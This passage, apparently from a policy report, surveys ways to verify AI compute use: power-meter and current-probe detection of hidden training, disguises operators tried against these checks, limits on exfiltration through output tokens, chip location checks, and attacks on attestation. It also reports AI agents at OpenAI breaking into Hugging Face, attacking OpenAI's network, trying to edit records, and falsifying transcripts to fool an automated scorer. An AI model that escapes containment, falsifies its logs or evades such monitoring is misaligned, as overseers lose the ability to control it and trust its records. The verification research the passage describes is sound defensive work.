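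Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's computing power, and Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 was already about two thirds of the stock Shavit assumed.

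The plan has large gaps, which Shavit lists as open problems. Repeating a whole training run to check the developer's record would take as much computing as the original run. There was no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Many chips already on the market also lacked the necessary security features.

### Chips, cables and sensors

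Two years later, Baker and colleagues worked out what a complete system might contain. Besides the three methods that rely on people, they describe three technical ones: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. They think a full version of any one of these technical methods could verify compliance alone, and that using several together would compensate for the weaknesses of each.

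Features inside the chip would reveal the most, since the chip handles the code and data directly. But the verifier has to trust the chip, and chip security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

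Taps and sensors avoid this problem because the verifier can supply them, and some types could be installed in existing data centres. But in July 2025 many of them did not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expected that operators could probably get around all the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Several experiments in 2026 give a first idea of the progress since then.

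### The rhythm of training

When many chips train one model together, the site's power use rises and falls about once a second, which is roughly how long a training step takes. In each step, the chips process some data and work out how the weights should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange results and wait for one another, and power use drops by about 30%. This cycle repeats until the run ends. Inference has no such shared cycle, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

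*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could detect this rhythm with a meter on a whole facility's power supply. The verifier would own the meter, so its readings would not pass through the operator's software.

The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when a network link gets congested. In simulations, a standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a frequency as it changes:

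1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical frequency in that piece.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much.

The best path gets a score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of pieces

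Even readings that are pure noise have a best path, so a score counts as a detection only if it exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows from a site running its declared inference would give a false alarm. At that threshold, the method detected every training run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the largest drift they tried.

A fairly ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths away the rhythm, and detection falls to 32%. Hourly readings from a power company would be useless for this.

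A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across windows and accuse the operator only when the total is strong enough. This method gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, close to the intended rate of 0.1%.

In tests against operators who knew the method and tried to hide, most attempts barely reduced detection. In the hardest case, 73% of five-minute windows looked innocent, but the test still caught 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% within a day by accumulating evidence across windows. Observing for longer after that would help little, because the test would never have caught 25 of the 200 runs.

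Hiding a training run also makes it less efficient. In the hardest case, the operator needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard, or 81% more after tuning the training settings for the concealed run. A less effective form of concealment needed 267% more, and the test detected every such run within six hours. These figures come from training a model with 30 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, so they could be quite different at full scale.

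If these rates held in practice, an accusation would be strong evidence of hidden training. A site with hidden training would be roughly 870 times as likely to be accused as an honest one (87% against 0.1%), so an accusation would raise a verifier's estimate of the probability of hidden training from, say, 1% to about 90%.

There are two reasons to be more cautious than that. First, all the power readings were simulated, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Second, the method responds to anything that repeats about once a second, including some honest inference, such as processing a large collection of documents in regular batches. A verifier would have to learn what is normal at each site first,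 and an alarm would be a reason to inspect the site rather than proof of a violation.

### Measuring a single chip

Measurements of real hardware exist for single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered training and inference for 17 language models, and 25 other states, from ordinary computing jobs to an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was most recognisable by the short dip in current when the chip updates the weights.

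Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had been given no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that rate to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

A classifier that learns from examples of cheating may miss a kind that nobody has thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the verifier record the chip doing its declared work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. This method needs no examples of training, and it tests the declaration directly.

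Kimpson tested the monitor on an H200 with 188 episodes of hidden training, the shortest lasting about five seconds. It detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. By the 3/n rule, 188 detections without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.6%. The tests also used a small model.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem at full scale. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get over 11,000 an hour. That rate is estimated from a single false alarm, so the real one could be much lower or higher. Large training runs use many chips at once, so the verifier could wait until hundreds of monitors raise the alarm together, but testing that would take far more than one chip.

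The monitor's accuracy also depends on how well declared work is recorded. In one trial, Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the data used to train the monitor on declared work. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so its output matched what a working monitor would produce at an honest site. Testing it on known training workloads exposed the fault, because a working monitor flagged all of them and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. This check doesn't reveal every kind of faulty recording, so the verifier also has to make sure that nothing undeclared runs during the recording.

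The evidence on power comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Baker led the 2025 study of verification methods and co-wrote the facility paper. Kulp worked on the 2025 study and the first H200 experiment. Both H200 experiments used a chip that Amodo Design provides for research. Measurements by another group on a cluster of chips would add more than another experiment on one H200.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

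A verifier can recognise that a data centre is training a model without knowing how much computing took place. Some rules depend on that total. For example, a US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter offers a possible check on the total amount of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how effective this check is. It defines β as the largest amount of hidden computing that the energy reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the most the machine could do over the same period in its declared number format. If β is 0.5, hidden work equal to half of that maximum could go unnoticed.

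The calculation starts from where the energy goes:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The verifier measures the total energy used and, for this calculation, assumes that the declared operations took place. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage, and even the values being multiplied. On an Nvidia A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. The overhead, the power the chip draws when it isn't computing, varied by about 41 watts.

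To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total that declared work at 2.19 picojoules and the highest overhead could explain. If the declared work actually took 1.10 picojoules per operation, a lot of energy is left that could have gone into something else. The declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, and the energy reading therefore allows hidden work of up to

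β(energy) = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation + range of overhead energy ÷ (lowest energy per hidden operation × capacity)

The lowest energy per hidden operation on the A100 was 0.51 picojoules, which gives

β(energy) = 2.14h + 0.26

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this second limit is

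β(time) = 2 × (1 − h)

β is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy, while the time limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet, at h = 0.42:

2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 ≈ 2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.16

In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations are faster.)

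The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that assumes every unknown quantity favours the operator at the same time, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested real A100s. They produced pairs of runs with matching energy totals, one with hidden work and one without, and the hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier who knows more can bring the ceiling down. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

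| What the verifier knows or assumes | Highest β |
|---|---|
| The energy total, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work really needs, from repeating it on similar hardware at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the two language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was never as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

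The last figure holds only under strict conditions. Verifiers have no deployable way to find out a chip's clock speed independently, and without knowing that speed, β stays near 1 even if they repeat the declared work. The condition about language-model layers is an assumption about work that verifiers, by definition, know nothing about.

Even an uncertainty of 0.059 would leave room for a serious project to go undetected. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this figure for one A100 and don't extend it to clusters. If it did apply to a cluster of 100,000 chips, the uncertainty would equal 5,900 chips running at full speed, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

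The two results are consistent, even though the same three people found power readings very useful in one paper and very weak in the other. If every operation in a training run took twice the energy, the power would rise and fall by a larger amount, but still about once a second. A verifier can therefore detect this rhythm without knowing the energy per operation, but needs that figure to estimate the total computation.

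A power meter is therefore best suited to a site that has declared no large training runs. It is a poor check on a declared number of FLOP. It is also weak at a site that openly trains models, because the power draw should show the rhythm of training anyway, and a second, undeclared run would be hard to distinguish from the declared one.

### What leaves the building

An operator gains little from hidden work unless the results leave the data centre. A record of everything that leaves can therefore help to test claims about compute as well as isolation. If the declared work explains everything in that record, the operator has had little opportunity to benefit from any other work.

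Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system for this:

1. Devices on every link between the cluster and the outside world compute hashes of all the traffic in both directions.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, with the time of each. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
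4. The operator supplies the data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hash and repeats the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.

The operator can't substitute other data afterwards, because the hash would no longer match. The verifier never reads customers' conversations or the company's code. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because simple optical splitters give each a copy of the light signal. The operator can use its copy to make sure only hashes reach the verifier.

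If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic the site has. As with Anthropic's test runs, much rarer problems would probably go unnoticed.

Step 4 is the hardest because a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random. The operator can record the random numbers so that the verifier can repeat the choices, but small rounding differences between chips can still change a token. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how much information in the output the repeated computation leaves unexplained. The better the repeated computation predicts a token, the less other information that token can carry. A token that the computation gave a probability p carries −log2(p) bits of unexplained information, which is about 0.1 bits when p is 93%.

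Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain after such checks, compared with a maximum of about 17 bits without them. That is a big reduction, but large data centres produce a lot of tokens. For 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, it comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a model of one terabyte in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every output. If the repeated computation matched the original exactly, the leftover would shrink towards zero. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek released software with V4 that makes results reproducible at little apparent cost in speed.

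A password or a yes-or-no answer takes so few bits that some way of sending it will probably remain under any realistic limit. Traffic checks are therefore much better at stopping an operator from exporting a secretly trained model than at stopping it from learning one fact from a hidden computation. They also don't prevent hidden work inside the building, so Cankaya and colleagues want other checks on how the chips' time is used.

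The proposal on unexplained information offers three ways to repeat the work without exposing secrets. The operator could rerun it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could rerun it inside one that the operator controls. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computation took place as stated.

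Neither design has been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Ensuring that data can leave only through the monitored links is harder, because it requires physical surveillance of the whole site. At OpenAI, a tap on the outer link would have recorded the traffic that agents sent out through the package server, but someone would still have had to check it.

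### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips already report their power use, temperature, clock speed and data transfers several times a second, and operators can collect these readings without slowing the chips down. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on such readings. Their data included 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning.

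According to Gargiulo and Kulp's summary, the classifier's average accuracy was 98.2% across twenty families of disguise, each new to it when tested. In the hardest case its accuracy was 42.6%, so it missed more than half of that training. The corresponding figure for Gargiulo and Kulp's own current probe was 48–88% before they added the extra rule. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the experiments used different models and recording lengths. The evidence for chip readings is broader, because Rahman and Tajdari tested nine types of chip and the probe studies tested only one.

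The larger weakness is that the operator controls the software that sends the readings to the verifier. A better classifier can't help if the data are false. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore suits an operator that wants to monitor its own customers, or a verifier with little reason to expect forgery. If the operator is hostile, the chip would have to sign its readings in a way the operator can't fake, which is a form of attestation.

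### Checking where the chips are

Checking chips' locations can confirm that those at a declared site are still there, but not what they are computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the best-developed method, in which a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. This is harder to fake than a GPS position reported by the chip or the location of its IP address.

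A chip's reply time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

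*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that measurements from several servers can narrow down a chip's location, and that satellite links might help near borders, where accuracy matters most. Scher and Thiergart still describe the precision as relatively low. The method can place a chip in a region but probably can't identify the building.

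Location checks are closer to everyday use than power meters or traffic hashing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a working but rudimentary prototype on H100s and says that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (1 December 2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States (newer cloud firms that specialise in AI chips) to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. IANS gives no accuracy figures for it.

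US law doesn't yet require location checks for exported AI chips, but a bill that would, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment on his account. It has decided to impose location checks on some of its own customers, so it is hard to argue that such checks are infeasible, at least when customers cooperate. This doesn't show whether the checks would work against smugglers.

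The bill would also accept facility inspections or company statements instead of a signal from the chip. A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a signal because it is only another declaration, while the chip's timed reply limits how far away the chip can be, whatever its owner says.

No location check reveals who is using a chip, so none would detect a customer in China who rents chips abroad.

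## How outside investigators get access to company records

A company's own records can often show who rents a cluster or what an agent did in a past test environment, which power meters and satellites can't. Outsiders can see these records if the company offers access or the law requires it. A company can also use hardware to prove which software its machines run, so that investigators depend less on its records.

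### Three investigators at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

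OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. The scope excluded whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and how well OpenAI had responded. It also excluded the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own network.

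The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't run it. Shortly before the first visit, METR had published a proposal asking for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigators interviewed nine researchers at OpenAI and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but did not get access to the training data.

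### How they found out what was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much of the activity these covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

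OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators found the likely author of 99 messages in a new sample of 100, which gives 95% confidence that agents outside the collection wrote fewer than about 5% of all the messages. They could find the exact action behind only 93 of the 100, partly because some transcripts were cut short. They estimate that the collection holds a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

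Other investigators can copy this check if they have two records of the same events. They should draw the sample themselves, because an operator that chooses the transcripts can leave a large gap even without meaning to. (OpenAI confirmed this gap itself, so it was probably not trying to hide the rest.)

The check also worked because the investigators could report its result. OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and in their second draft they warned that important events could be missing. Without that warning, readers might have assumed that the 285 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, were a thorough record.

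### When the log itself is false

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, but Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed subtler ones.

A complete log can still be wrong, so an investigator needs a second record that the agents could not have altered. The message board was a second record, but the agents wrote it, and it was on the package server they had attacked. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded. Hugging Face's logs were better protected because another company kept them. In October, METR argued that developers should treat tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical.

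The investigators had a similar problem with their analysis. They had too much text to read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. It would be safer to have a different developer's model repeat at least part of such an analysis.

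### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while the private version quoted more than 100.

In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the company had dictated the terms. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI provided data from only one week, and asks whether it refused any requests. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more generally that METR can't be a real check on a company that can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges adds that some METR staff have such close social ties to AI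 companies that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

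The investigation was not independent by the standards of a financial audit. Its account of what the agents did is still good evidence, because much of it is embarrassing for OpenAI and the investigators explain how they checked it. But the report can't support any conclusion about what happened before or after the agreed dates. Its lack of criticism of OpenAI's response is also not evidence that OpenAI responded well, because the response was outside the investigation's scope.

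### Better terms of access

In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model with public weights, for misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish (METR, 2025). In October 2026, Anthropic could still veto a review of part of its August risk report, but it removed nothing from the review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

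Anthropic had agreed to that review before it adopted new terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of six METR researchers was getting access similar to an employee's, with company laptops and office space. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and drew on extensive non-public data.

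| Work under review | What the reviewers saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests (October 2025) | The methods and results of one set of experiments | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| The Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) | Transcripts, messages and interviews | OpenAI could redact non-public information but not the general terms |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment (October 2026) | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
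| Anthropic's section on automated research (November 2026) | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's models and practices (from October 2026) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic can redact only in agreed categories, and METR can say whether it finds a redaction justified |

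Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't publish but wants evaluators to see. METR's team may therefore be able to compare a compute figure with internal records, although the two reviews of the August report are about risk. Anthropic can redact details of its model architectures, so a published check might leave out the number of active parameters, which readers would need to repeat the arithmetic.

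Cotra (2026), one of the OpenAI investigators, has warned against relying too much on this kind of private checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly falsify. Claims about compute and networks are easier to check, since a number of chip-hours or a list of permitted destinations is either right or wrong. But if the records stay private, the public still has to trust the evaluator.

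### What the EU can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The company has two weeks from the day the model reaches the threshold, or from the day it learns that the model will, so the notice may be due before training ends. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, count compute used for fine-tuning and generating training data toward the total, along with the main training run.

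The estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning, and an extra 4% would take it over the threshold at which the duty applies. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 accept estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design, provided the company believes they are within 30% of the true figure. An estimate could therefore follow the guidelines and still put a model like V4-Pro on the wrong side of the threshold.

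Developers must also keep technical documents that state the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they are in the high-risk group that the threshold is meant to identify. Because these duties apply to individual models, a company doesn't have to list all its chips and could legally leave out a cluster used for other work.

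Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can:

- demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include the source code;
- require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

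The fines also apply to companies that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. A company that gave the Commission 30% of the relevant transcripts and presented them as the full set would risk a fine, whereas METR could only ask for the rest. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't provide for inspectors to enter a data centre. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn the Commission's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

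The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after both companies disclosed the break-ins by their agents. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

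Some lawyers argue that this testing falls outside the Act, which exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes a test whose agents reach the internet against the developer's wishes.

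### What US law requires

For about fifteen months, the United States had a rule aimed directly at undisclosed clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is better known for its reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations. But it also told the government to require reports from anyone who had a very large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. Until officials set a permanent definition, this meant machines in one data centre, joined by fast links, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. In H100s running 16-bit arithmetic, that is

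10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips,

or about half as many in 8-bit arithmetic. An operator could have avoided the rule by splitting the chips between sites. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regular reports under the order, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but doesn't require them to publish how much compute they use. They must report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count,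 but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break into another company without its developer having to report it under this law.

If developers redact documents that the California law requires them to publish, they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. That rule doesn't cover server logs or transcripts, which an investigator would need more than those documents.

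A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 allows the attorney general to demand information about an AI system after a complaint, including its purpose, its training data and how the developer monitors it. The law doesn't list compute, but it also covers other relevant documents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

No federal agency investigates AI incidents the way crash investigators examine accidents. Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions can compel evidence and preserve records. Congress has mostly asked questions. Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer his, and Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 more (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September,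 at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A company doesn't have to hand over records in response to a letter, but a committee can compel it to with a subpoena.

Six members of the House proposed a bill in July 2026 that would require auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to check the security of the most powerful models, according to a Reuters report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The main weakness of audits by invitation is that the developer chooses whether they take place, and the bill would remove that choice.

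### What Apple's servers can prove

Attestation could reduce how much an outsider has to take on trust. The best-known example in consumer AI is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's documentation describes roughly this process:

1. Apple records a hash of each version of the server software in a public log, where it can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them.
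2. When a server starts, a security chip measures the software and signs the result, together with an encryption key that belongs to that server.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the software's hash in the public log.
4. If both are in order, the device encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Outsiders can download the software listed in the log and run it on their own Macs in a virtual copy of the server. Apple has also published the source code for some parts that are critical to security, and in October 2024 it offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. If Apple showed researchers one version and ran another, either users' devices would reject the servers or the other version would appear in the log, and researchers could ask about it.

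Suppose Apple claims that its servers don't pass users' questions to anyone else. A researcher can search the server software for any component that could send them out. Apple says the servers have no remote login tool for staff and can send out only certain predefined logs and measurements. If the researcher confirms this, the result applies to every request to a server running that version of the software. Reading 1,000 random logs could only help estimate an upper limit on how often violations occur.

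Attestation covers only the software on enrolled servers, not Apple's other machines. If that software sent a query to an outside search service, attestation would not show what the service did with it. Attestation also relies on Apple, which both designs the security chip and runs the servers. Apple tries to reduce this reliance by having an outside observer monitor its hardware inspections before installation.

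A similar system could support a claim that an AI agent is isolated. The operator could attest only the proxy on the agent's route to the internet and publish the proxy's software and list of permitted destinations, without revealing its model. The verifier would still need to establish that the agent had no other route.

Attestation would probably not have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because they exploited weaknesses in a package server that OpenAI had installed on purpose. A signed statement can confirm that the intended software started, but not that it is secure.

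### Attacks on trusted hardware

Three attacks published in October 2025 weaken this kind of proof. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat security features in Intel or AMD processors by tampering with the connection to the memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make a machine appear to run approved software while it runs something else. TEE.fail showed that this could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips too.

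Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for customers worried about hackers on the internet, but it is a serious problem for a verifier because the operator owns the servers and can open them at any time.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. StackWarp, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA published in January 2026, affects AMD processors and needs only administrator control of the server, which an operator always has. AMD released a fix, so a verifier should check that the attestation covers the version of the processor's built-in software and that this version is up to date.

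None of these four projects tested Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. For other hardware, attestation is good evidence that outsiders or careless staff have not compromised a system, but much weaker evidence that an operator willing to cheat has not. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make physical tampering riskier, but they would also bring back the human inspectors that attestation was supposed to make less necessary.

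### What to ask for

An investigator should settle the following points in writing before starting, whether the access comes from an invitation or a legal order:

1. Dates. The period should start well before the first known event and run until the company can show that the activity stopped. The investigator should be able to extend it if the records point to something earlier.
2. Complete logs. The company should stop deleting records at once, list every system that keeps them, and explain how it selected any sample. The investigator should be free to draw random samples and compare one log with another.
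3. Network records held by a third party. These could come from a cloud host, an internet provider or the company at the other end of a connection.
4. Contracts and bills. For a claim about compute, these should cover every supplier, including intermediaries, and show how many chips the developer could use, of which type and during which months. Usage records can then show how much of that capacity it used.
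5. Access to the system and to staff. The company should keep the model that was involved, with its original settings, so that the investigator can run it again. Employees should be able to talk without a manager present.
6. The right to publish. The company can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it should have no veto. The investigator should always be free to disclose the scope, any refused requests, and whether a redaction affects the conclusions.
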